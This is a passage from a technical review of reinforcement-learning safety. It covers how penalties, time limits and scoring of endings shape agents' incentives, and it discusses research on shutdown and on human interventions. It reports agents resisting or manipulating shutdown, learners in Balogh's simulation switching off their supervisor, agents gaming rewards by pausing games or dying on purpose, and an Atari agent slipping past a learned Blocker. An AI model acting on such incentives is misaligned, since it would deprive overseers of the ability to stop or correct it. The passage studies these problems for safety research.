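Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an even simpler example of a penalty that is too weak. An agent has to reach a goal two moves away, but an unsafe state is only one move away. The agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches one of the two. If the move into the unsafe state is penalized like any other, the agent loses 1 point by going there and 2 by going to the goal. The best policy enters the unsafe state every time, because that ends the episode with the smallest loss. The penalty for entering the unsafe state has to exceed 2 points to make the goal the better choice. If the second move towards the goal failed half the time, the agent would need two tries at it on average,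 and the penalty would have to exceed 3.

### When death is worth zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved similar results for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It updates those weights as it observes the world and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what very capable agents might do.

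AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, AIXI has a 10% chance of dying at that step, and that 10% contributes nothing to the expected reward. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though nobody wrote such a state into its model.

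They then considered a version of the agent that knows its environment exactly. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some action leads to a positive expected reward, this agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer could cause this switch by subtracting 1 from every reward, much as subtracting 5 made the drone dive. The switch happens because the reward for death stays at 0, which is the lowest possible reward before the subtraction and the highest after it. The designer can prevent the switch by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

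These theorems apply only to actions that bring certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of dying if it earns enough in the meantime, as the drone does on the low path when there is no ruin penalty.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard. Such an agent would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The drone with negative rewards, for instance, would dive wherever it was, even over a crowd.

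AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it must estimate the risk of death from experience. Martin and colleagues proved that the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, whatever the true risk. Suppose it compares two hypotheses. Under one, every step carries a 1% risk of death. The other is identical except that nothing can kill the agent. The probability of surviving a step is 0.99 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. If the odds start even, they fall to about 1 to 20 after 300 steps, even if the true risk is 1%.

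Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. The greater the danger, the faster a surviving agent becomes confident that it is safe. With a 10% risk at every step, the odds of the risky hypothesis fall from even to about 1 in 20 after 29 steps.

AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks that it has repeatedly taken. Suppose it can either stay where it is in perfect safety or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, its survival is no evidence about whether the jump is fatal, so it may go on expecting the jump to kill it.

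Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. An agent trained in a simulator can learn from its own crashes, because the training algorithm records them and then starts another episode. The result applies more directly to an agent that learns during a single run in the real world and has no records of what happened to other agents.

### Time limits that look like endings

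In the drone's training, a time limit can have the same effect on its value estimates as a risk of death. Suppose the drone flies the high path in episodes of 100 steps, can't see the clock, and trains with code that treats the time limit as a true ending. The algorithm then bootstraps in 99 steps out of 100 but not in the last. The drone's situation looks the same each time, so its estimate settles on an average of the two:

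V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V,

which gives about 50 instead of 100. This is exactly what the high path would be worth if every step carried a 1% chance of a crash and there was no penalty.

The error also makes the drone less careful. Because its estimate of future reward is half what it should be, it underestimates how much reward a crash would lose. The penalty needed to keep it on the high path rises from about 102 to about 152. If a designer had worked out the correct threshold and set C at 103, the drone would still fly low.

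Bootstrapping at the cut-off too, which is Pardo and colleagues' remedy for limits that exist only in training, corrects the error. With n steps left before the limit, the value of a state is

expected discounted rewards until the limit + γⁿ × expected value of the last state.

At the start of a 100-step episode on the high path, the first part is 63.4. The second is 0.366 × 100, or 36.6, so the total is the correct value of 100.

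One test of the remedy used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent trained to treat the time limit as a true ending learned always to head for the nearest goal. An agent trained with the remedy, which counts the reward expected after the time limit, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid. That is the best policy when there is no real deadline. In another test, agents had to push a cube to a series of targets. They trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach only one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with the remedy reached far more targets than the standard one.

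*Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant improvements from the same change in simulated walking tasks, particularly for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily than others. The error does no harm to a robot that always falls before the limit, but it distorts the robot's value estimates more as the robot gets better at staying up and more of its episodes end at the limit.

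The remedy relies on reasonable estimates for the states where episodes stop. If episodes are short and always start from the same point, the agent may never reach some parts of the environment, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state. They also note that the method works for any interruption that isn't part of the task, which could include an overseer stopping the agent.

If the deadline is real, crediting the agent with later reward would be a mistake. Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem shows how much the best policy can depend on whether the deadline is real. An agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 for every further step. With a real deadline, the agent should wait until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty. If the task continues past the time limit and γ is 0.99,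 the agent should never jump, because being in the trap is worth −100.

### Games paused and lives lost on purpose

Some programs that play video games have put off the end of a game, and others have sought it out. In 2013 a programmer built one that plays Nintendo games. From a short recording of human play, it identified numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, then searched ahead for sequences of button presses that would raise them further. It had no explicit penalty for losing.

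In Tetris, the program stacked pieces badly and didn't complete any lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when down to its last life. When its search found a promising sequence of moves, it resumed and killed three monsters. Some numbers in the game's memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising during a pause, so pausing probably counted as slight progress.

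The same program sometimes lost lives needlessly. In Super Mario Bros., it jumped into an easily avoidable pit, probably because dying sent Mario back by only one screen and the number of lives wasn't part of its objective. Losing a life barely reduced what it could achieve afterward, whereas losing the game in Tetris would have ended its progress.

Other programs have avoided successful endings. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a boat in a racing game that learned to circle endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Similarly, the agent on Russell and Norvig's grid stays out of the +1 exit when every step earns a positive reward.

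*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement-learning agents that learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1 of Road Runner, an Atari game in which a coyote chases the player. Dying then lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play.

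The agent dies to gain points, not to avoid a loss. It earns little on Level 2 because that level takes a long time to master, and by returning to Level 1 it misses the practice it needs. Saunders and colleagues think a human player would never get stuck this way. The game continues after the death, so the agent is choosing between two ways of continuing. A penalty for losing a life would stop it only if the penalty outweighed the extra points from repeating Level 1.

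## Does a ruin penalty make an agent resist shutdown?

An agent puts off the end of a run when continuing is worth more to it than ending, and it faces the same choice when ordered to shut down. Whether a ruin penalty makes the drone defy the order depends on which endings are penalized. If the penalty applies only to crashes, increasing it makes the drone less willing to take risks to stay on. If it applies to every ending, including shutdown, it gives the drone a reason to resist.

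### Three ways to score a shutdown

Suppose the drone is on the high path, where its future reward is worth 100, and its operator orders it to land and shut down. The drone can ignore the order by flying out of radio range, but this causes a crash with probability q. Leaving out the discount for a single step, ignoring the order is worth

100(1 − q) − qC.

If the designer scores shutdown as 0, the drone ignores the order whenever this expression is positive, which happens when q is below 100/(100 + C). Without a ruin penalty, it ignores the order unless a crash is certain. A penalty of 200 lowers the threshold for q to 33%, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 9%.

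If the designer gives shutdown the same penalty as a crash, obeying is worth −C. Ignoring the order is better by (1 − q)(100 + C), which is positive for every q below 1. With C at 1,000, a drone with a 99% chance of crashing still ignores the order, because its expected loss is 989 points if it ignores the order and 1,000 if it obeys.

A designer can also give the drone 100 for shutting down, the same as it gets for continuing without a crash. The drone then gains nothing by ignoring the order, and if there is any risk q of a crash, it expects to lose q(100 + C) by doing so.

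| Score for shutdown | Ignores the order at C = 200 | Ignores the order at C = 1,000 | Most it would give up to block the order safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | if q is below 33% | if q is below 9% | 100 |
| −C | if q is below 100% | if q is below 100% | 100 + C |
| 100 | never | never | 0 |

A penalty that applies only to crashes deters only resistance that might cause a crash. If the drone can jam its own receiver without risking a crash, it will do so whether C is 0 or a million.

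Making the drone more far-sighted is a worse way to keep it careful than penalizing crashes. Without a penalty, a discount factor of about 0.995 keeps the drone on the high path, but it also raises the value of its future there to about 200, so the drone would give up as much as that in reward to avoid a shutdown. A crash penalty also keeps it on the high path, but leaves that amount at 100.

A ruin penalty can also make shutdown too attractive. Suppose the weather worsens, so that every path earns 1 per step with a 1% chance of a crash. With C at 200, continuing is worth about −49. If only the operator can end the flight, and shutdown scores 0, the drone would give up as much as 49 points to bring about a shutdown. For example, it might swoop at windows until the operator ended the flight. A fixed credit of 100 would strengthen this incentive by making shutdown 149 points better than flying,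 so the credit has to change with the value of continuing.

An agent that seeks shutdown can pass a simple test for not resisting it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as non-resistant if it goes to a shutdown state. An optimal agent does this when its rewards are negative everywhere else. The paper acknowledges that an agent could also meet this definition after resisting for a while or improperly influencing the decision to shut it down.

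### What a shutdown button has to be worth

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Corrigibility* (2015). In their model, the agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, one utility function applies. If they do, the agent gets a fixed utility S for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent may also have a manipulative first action, which gives up some utility but changes the probability that the programmers press the button. They proved that the agent will give up utility to prevent the press if S is low enough, and to cause it if S is high enough.

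For example, suppose the drone's operator is 50% likely to press the button. By spending 5 points on a display of good behaviour, the drone can reduce this to 10%. Its expected scores are

no display: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × S

display: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × S.

The display is worthwhile when S is below 88.75. If the drone could instead give up 5 points to behave alarmingly and raise the probability to 90%, it would do so when S was above 101.25. Between those values it does neither. As manipulation takes fewer points, both thresholds approach 100, so when it takes none, the drone has no incentive to manipulate only if S is exactly 100.

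A penalty on shutdown moves S far below this range. The drone would give up as much as 44 points for the display if S were 0, and as much as 133 points if S were −200, which is more than its whole future is worth.

A score above the range is dangerous too. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants its button pressed, but can't reach it, may do deliberate harm to persuade the programmers to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents that want to shut down. It argues that shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it instead of gathering resources. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off. The proposal is more plausible for an agent that can reach its button than for one that has to provoke somebody else into pressing it.

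Soares and colleagues doubt that a designer could simply leave shutdown at 0 and add a separate penalty for blocking the button, because the agent would still be better off if it stayed on. The penalty would only lead it to look for other ways to influence the programmers, ones the designer's definition of blocking didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

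They prefer to make S equal to the utility available if nobody presses the button, which is the third way of scoring the drone's shutdown. This solves their small example but gives the agent no reason to protect the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains that an agent credited this way allows the shutdown if avoiding it would lower its utility even slightly, but avoids the shutdown if it can put the button's parts to slightly better use. A drone that could earn 101 instead of 100 by discarding its radio receiver to save weight would discard it.

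### From preferences to actions

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a similar result for a wider class of agents. Thornley's agent has finished training and can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

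The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
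- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first in place of the second.

In the proof, the agent looks ahead, so it treats each action as a gamble between a future where the shutdown button is pressed and one where it isn't. If it prefers the future where the button isn't pressed, it prefers the action that makes that future most likely. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because manipulation has no downside for the agent in this setting. So the theorem covers a drone that can jam its receiver safely, but not one that risks crashing when it ignores an order.

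An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard to arrange for a useful agent. Take an agent that looks for facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers finding more facts to fewer. If each run can yield between zero and five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent can compare every pair of runs and its preferences are transitive. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to the short run with three. It can therefore be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want either a longer or a shorter run. Thornley proposes training agents that can't compare every pair.

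According to the third theorem, an agent that will sometimes accept less now for more later will also, in some cases, accept less now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Suppose shutdown scores 0 and the drone knows that a shutdown order will arrive in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up as much as 37 points now to prevent the order. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up less than a thousandth of a point. If shutdown carried a penalty of 200, the drone with the 0.99 discount factor would give up as much as 110 points.

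### When the order is itself a warning

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does before anyone asks it to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may change that preference when asked to shut down.

A shutdown request could make the agent comply by changing its beliefs. People usually stop a machine because they have seen a problem, so the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose the drone learns from the request that it has a 50% chance of crashing if it flies on. With no ruin penalty, flying on is still worth 50, so the drone ignores the request. With a penalty of 200 on crashes alone, flying on is worth −50, so the drone obeys. But if shutdown carries the same penalty, shutting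 down is worth −200, so the drone flies on.

This is the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which proves that a robot has an incentive to let a rational human switch it off. For the drone, it works only when the drone's objective takes account of the operator's reason for stopping it. An operator might order a shutdown to fix an error in the reward function or because the working day is over. Neither reason makes a crash more likely, so neither gives the drone a reason to obey. Soares and colleagues give a more extreme case, an agent unsure how best to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

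An agent that respects people's wishes could also care about a request in its own right. It wouldn't be indifferent between obeying an order and evading it, even if everything else turned out the same, so it wouldn't meet Thornley's condition about button manipulation. Thornley considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

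Thorstad asks whether the theorem supports the claim that people couldn't stop an agent before it destroyed humanity, and that claim requires much more than a drone that won't land. The objection about respect also doesn't apply to the drone as described so far, because its objective includes inspection points and crashes but not its operator's wishes. A designer who wants the drone to respect orders has to put that into the objective or the training.

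### Avoiding shutdown without any penalty

Thornley's theorem takes the agent's preferences as given. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many reward functions would make an agent prefer to stay on. Every state in the model has a reward, including the shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, so only where the agent ends up matters.

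Suppose the drone can end up shut down, hovering over a roof, or hovering over a yard. A designer assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. If there were 99 places to hover and 100 different rewards, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible assignments.

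Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If an agent could settle in at least two places other than shutdown, then for any reward function, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of the ways its rewards could be reassigned to different states. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost on the left is about to catch the player. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the best policy is not to go left.

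The model contains no ruin penalty, and it gives the same result for a crash as for a shutdown, because each is a single state the agent can't leave. Many reward functions lead the agent to avoid both, because staying on leaves it more states to reach. A designer has to add something to make an agent avoid crashes but accept shutdown.

Turner and colleagues list several limits of their theorem. It covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained agents are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. It also counts all reassignments equally, although designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

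*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that counting reward functions is little evidence of how an agent will behave, because an agent maximises the reward function it has, not rearrangements of it. Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how a designer defines the states. If the designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With ten Dreamland states and two places to hover, Dreamland contains the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve.

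Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but designers could then solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, as if they were one state. But then rewards are not assigned to states independently, and the number of states no longer predicts what an agent will do. The same objection applies to crashes. A designer who listed a hundred kinds of wreckage as separate states could make crashing look optimal under most reward functions.

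The drone resists shutdown because its designer chose 1 per step for flying and 0 for shutdown, regardless of how many other goals would favor resisting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar argument for goals in general. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown leaves less of it achieved, whatever most other goals would imply. The conclusion is weaker for an agent with several goals. As Thorstad notes, money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank for it.

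### What training leaves undecided

A designer can score shutdown correctly and still get an agent that values it differently. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study what an agent might learn when training doesn't cover every situation. They define the training-compatible goals as the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

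The way episodes end can create the same ambiguity. Suppose each of the drone's training episodes either ended in a crash, with a penalty of 200, or reached a time limit past which the algorithm correctly kept bootstrapping. Every ending the drone experienced was then a crash, so avoiding crashes and avoiding endings required the same actions throughout training. They would first require different actions when an operator ordered the drone to shut down.

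The drone might also learn something in between. Say its neural network transfers a tenth of the crash penalty to shutdown, because the two look alike in some respects. Obeying then seems to be worth −0.1C, and the drone ignores the order when

q < (100 + 0.1C)/(100 + C).

With C at 200, the drone will accept a crash risk of up to 40% to avoid shutting down, instead of 33%. With C at 1,000, the limit is 18% instead of 9%. However high the designer sets C, the drone will accept any crash risk below 10%. It will also give up more points for a safe way to block the order, up to 120 at C = 200 and up to 200 at C = 1,000. A heavier penalty therefore still discourages risky resistance but encourages safe resistance.

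Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers a more general case. The agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards gives another goal compatible with training. Suppose shutting down is best under one goal, and the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit forever. Under the new goal the agent carries on, because it can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% with nine states.

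The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that the agent discounts the future only lightly. It also assumes that no reward is negative, so it does not cover ruin penalties. Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent's goal is chosen at random. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or scare children with it, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that the person will walk away. The person has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. Trained networks also learn general features, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. On this view, an agent that has learned to honour requests will probably honour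 a new request to shut down.

This is a good objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), but it doesn't imply that training will favour obedience. How an agent generalises depends on its experience. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about requests and reasons, whereas the drone's only relevant experience is of crashes. In both a crash and a shutdown, the motors stop and no more reward arrives, so generalising from features could lead the drone to treat shutdown as a kind of crash. Thorstad accepts that current training may give agents too little experience of shutdown requests and that including more could improve safety. Tests on language models provide some direct evidence of resistance, though Thorstad considers it too limited to support fears of a catastrophe.

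### A learner that can switch off its supervisor

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, November 2026) reports a small simulation in which resistance means disabling the supervisor. The title refers to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that machines should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh reverses the roles, so the learner is the child and another network supervises it.

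People in the simulated world ask for water. When no request is pending, a new one arrives with probability p = 0.5 per step, and the learner has two steps to bring the water. It earns R = 3 for doing so and r for each step it spends on its own task. If it proposes a harmful action, such as letting a request expire, the supervisor ends the learner's run and serves the water itself. Under this rule, the learner can never increase its total reward by neglecting a request, however large r is. A fixed penalty c is weaker, because neglect increases total reward once r exceeds R + c, which is 103 when c is 100.

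But the learner can also spend one step disabling the supervisor and then work on its own task forever. The closest comparison comes when a request has one step left. Serving it earns R and leaves the supervisor in place. Disabling the supervisor earns nothing on that step and r on every later one, which is worth γr/(1 − γ). The two options are equal when

R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp),

which is 0.8165 at the discount factor of 0.95 that Balogh used. With R at 3, disabling the supervisor therefore pays once r exceeds about 3.7. At r = 3, keeping the supervisor is worth 60 and disabling it 57. At r = 6, they are worth about 104 and 114.

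Balogh ran the simulation at r = 6 with five random seeds for each version of the training. In every version where the supervisor ended the run after a mistake, all five learners frequently switched the supervisor off. When the supervisor instead corrected the mistake and let the run continue, the probability of a switch-off rounded to zero. Those learners left the supervisor on because it did the serving for them, not because they had learned to care for anyone.

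The simulation mostly confirms the formula. The world is tiny, and Balogh computed the learning updates from an exact model of it instead of from sampled experience, so the learners had little chance to miss the best policy. The simulation also shows that a rule can make harmful actions unprofitable and still leave an agent with a reason to remove whoever enforces it. Adding a ruin penalty to the supervisor's stops wouldn't change the threshold of 0.8165, because a skilled learner avoids those stops whether it serves the water or disables the supervisor. A learner that still made mistakes would sometimes incur the penalty while the supervisor was on, so a heavier penalty would give it more reason to switch the supervisor off.

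## Do agents penalised for human interventions learn to be safe, or only to avoid the intervention?

Unlike Balogh's learner, many agents in training can't switch off their supervisor, which may be a safety driver with a second set of pedals or a program that overrides dangerous commands. If each override carries a penalty, the agent can learn what the supervisor treats as dangerous without first having an accident. But the agent learns from the overrides rather than from the danger itself, and the supervisor may miss a danger or step in when there is none.

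In some systems, the run continues after an override. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car in heavy traffic and subtracted 10 points whenever a human driver, or a model of one, took over, the same penalty as for a collision. The takeover penalty applied only to the first step, because the human chose the actions after that, and the car could still go on to reach its goal and earn 10 points. Other designers end the run at the override, or treat the override as an absorbing failure with its own penalty.

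### Blocking and penalising

Saunders and colleagues tried blocking and penalising together on three Atari games, and chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on Level 1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalised the agent for proposing it. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

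Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001.

A comparison group of agents received the penalty, but nobody blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so the failure wasn't due to too small a penalty. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a catastrophe could reduce the agent's reward by no more than a single success could increase it. This may have contributed to the failure there, but the experiment didn't test the effect of clipping separately.

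Saunders and colleagues traced the failures in Pong to forgetting, the same problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve. The agent with the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about 1.2 times per 100 episodes after it had mastered the game. That rate fell to 0.3 when the experimenters stopped its learning, and to zero when they also made it always take its most likely action. While the agent was still learning, its probability of attempting the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agent had mostly learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, but it was reliably safe only because the Blocker remained active.

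An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. At first it stopped the agent from dying on purpose to repeat Level 1 for extra points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't classify this as dangerous, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The experimenters spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

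A Blocker is also harder to train when the agent behaves well. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame and about one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

### Matching a safe backup policy

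The best theoretical case for penalising interventions comes from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, though it may be poor at the task. For each action the agent proposes, the method estimates the risk of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. The backup policy intervenes when

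risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup's own action > η,

where η is a small threshold. The rule compares two risks, so it doesn't intervene in states where the backup policy would be just as likely to fail.

The agent learns from a modified version of its task, which the paper calls a surrogate problem. The two are identical until an intervention. In the real task, the backup policy then steers the agent to safety, but in the surrogate problem the agent enters an absorbing state, receives a penalty c, and gets no further reward. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train on this problem.

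Suppose the trained policy scores within ε of the best possible score on the surrogate problem. Wagener and colleagues proved that when it runs without the backup policy,

its risk of failure ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/c.

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. Later failures add slightly less to the risks because of discounting. If the rule is exact and η is zero, the middle term disappears. If the backup policy then fails 1% of the time and ε = 0.05, the trained policy fails at most 6% of the time when c is 1 and at most 1.5% when c is 10.

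There is a price in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy can fall short of any other policy's return by as much as

(c + 1/(1 − γ)) × (probability that the other policy triggers an intervention) + ε.

If the best policy would trigger an intervention 2% of the time and γ is 0.99, this is about 2.1 points out of a possible 100 at c = 1 and 2.3 at c = 10.

The experiments used a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With one intervention rule, which planned 16 steps ahead, the robot had very few violations during training and stayed safe after the experimenters removed the rule. Larger penalties made the robot safer and lowered its return, as the two bounds suggest. But the bounds don't guarantee anything here, because the threshold was 0.2, so at γ = 0.99 the middle term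 of the first bound is at least 20, while a probability can't exceed 1.

A simpler rule looked only one step ahead and ended the episode if the robot was about to leave a range slightly narrower than the limit. The robot never violated the limit in training, but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably fired too late, in states where every available action would have triggered it. Their theory requires that wherever an intervention can happen, the agent has an action that avoids it. When this holds, the best policy never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty. The same requirement applies when the backup is outside the agent's control, such as a kill switch.

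Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by entering a state where every action triggers an intervention, or stay safe and earn nothing. Entering is worth 1 − γc, where c is the penalty and γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 the agent enters unless c is above about 1.01. If the intervention comes 100 steps later, c has to exceed 2.7. This is the same problem as the canyon, with the intervention in place of the rock wall. In the cheetah tests, the robot learned to be safe with any non-zero penalty under the rule that planned ahead, but needed a fairly large one under the one-step rule.

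### An observer who loses patience

A human overseer may react to a run of small annoyances and not to one dangerous action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, introduced earlier for its outside observer, gives the probability of a stop at each step as

1 / (1 + e^(b − total)),

where the total is the discomfort so far and b measures the observer's patience. With b = 4, a total of 2 gives a 12% chance of a stop and a total of 5 gives 73%. The paper's method estimates the discomfort attached to each action from when the stops happen. It then shows the agent a running total and discounts future reward by the estimated chance of surviving to collect it.

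In a driving game, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. An ordinary agent scored 5.3, one with a fixed penalty for being stopped scored 5.9, and one that estimated the passenger's discomfort scored 8.7. In a version based on 512 stops by five human supervisors, the scores were 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3, in the same order. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the fixed penalty did worse than no penalty, with scores of 1.4, 0.5 and 8.2. A single penalty at the end of a run tells the agent little about which of its earlier actions caused the stop.

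The paper argues that avoiding a stop and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. But its scores measure only reward, so they don't show how comfortable the passengers were. The model also lets an agent make up for bad behaviour, because some actions can have negative discomfort. A driver with a total discomfort of 5 could perform a pleasing manoeuvre worth −3 and reduce the chance of a stop from 73% to 12%. The passenger in the driving game also forgot anything more than 30 decisions old, so a driver could be stopped less often by spreading out the same number of risks.

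### What avoiding interventions leaves open

In these methods the agent also receives a reward for the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose only feedback is interventions. When the supervisor uses an emergency stop, the agent learns that something was wrong but not what it should have done.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The rate of interventions is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the lowest rate form one face of the solid. That face is a single point if the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one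 state, the face contains many policies and the agent has no reason to prefer the good ones.

Call this set of policies M, and let J be a policy's true reward per step, discounted in the same way. The paper measures how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward within the set:

gap = max [J(π) − J(π′)], over all π and π′ in M.

A small gap means that any policy that minimises interventions is nearly as good as the best one in the set. Suppose the operator stops the drone if and only if it takes the low path. Flying high earns 1 per step and staying parked earns 0, and neither leads to a stop. The gap is therefore at least 1, which is all that the safe drone could earn.

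The main comparison is with RLIF, a method that Luo, Dong and colleagues published in 2024. It gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. It also uses an entropy bonus, so when the bonus is small it picks, in effect, the most random of the policies that avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues propose an alternative called RIFT, which starts from a policy with some knowledge of the task, usually learned by imitation, and maximises

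−(interventions) − ω × (divergence from the starting policy).

With a small ω, RIFT picks the policy that avoids interventions while changing the starting policy as little as possible.

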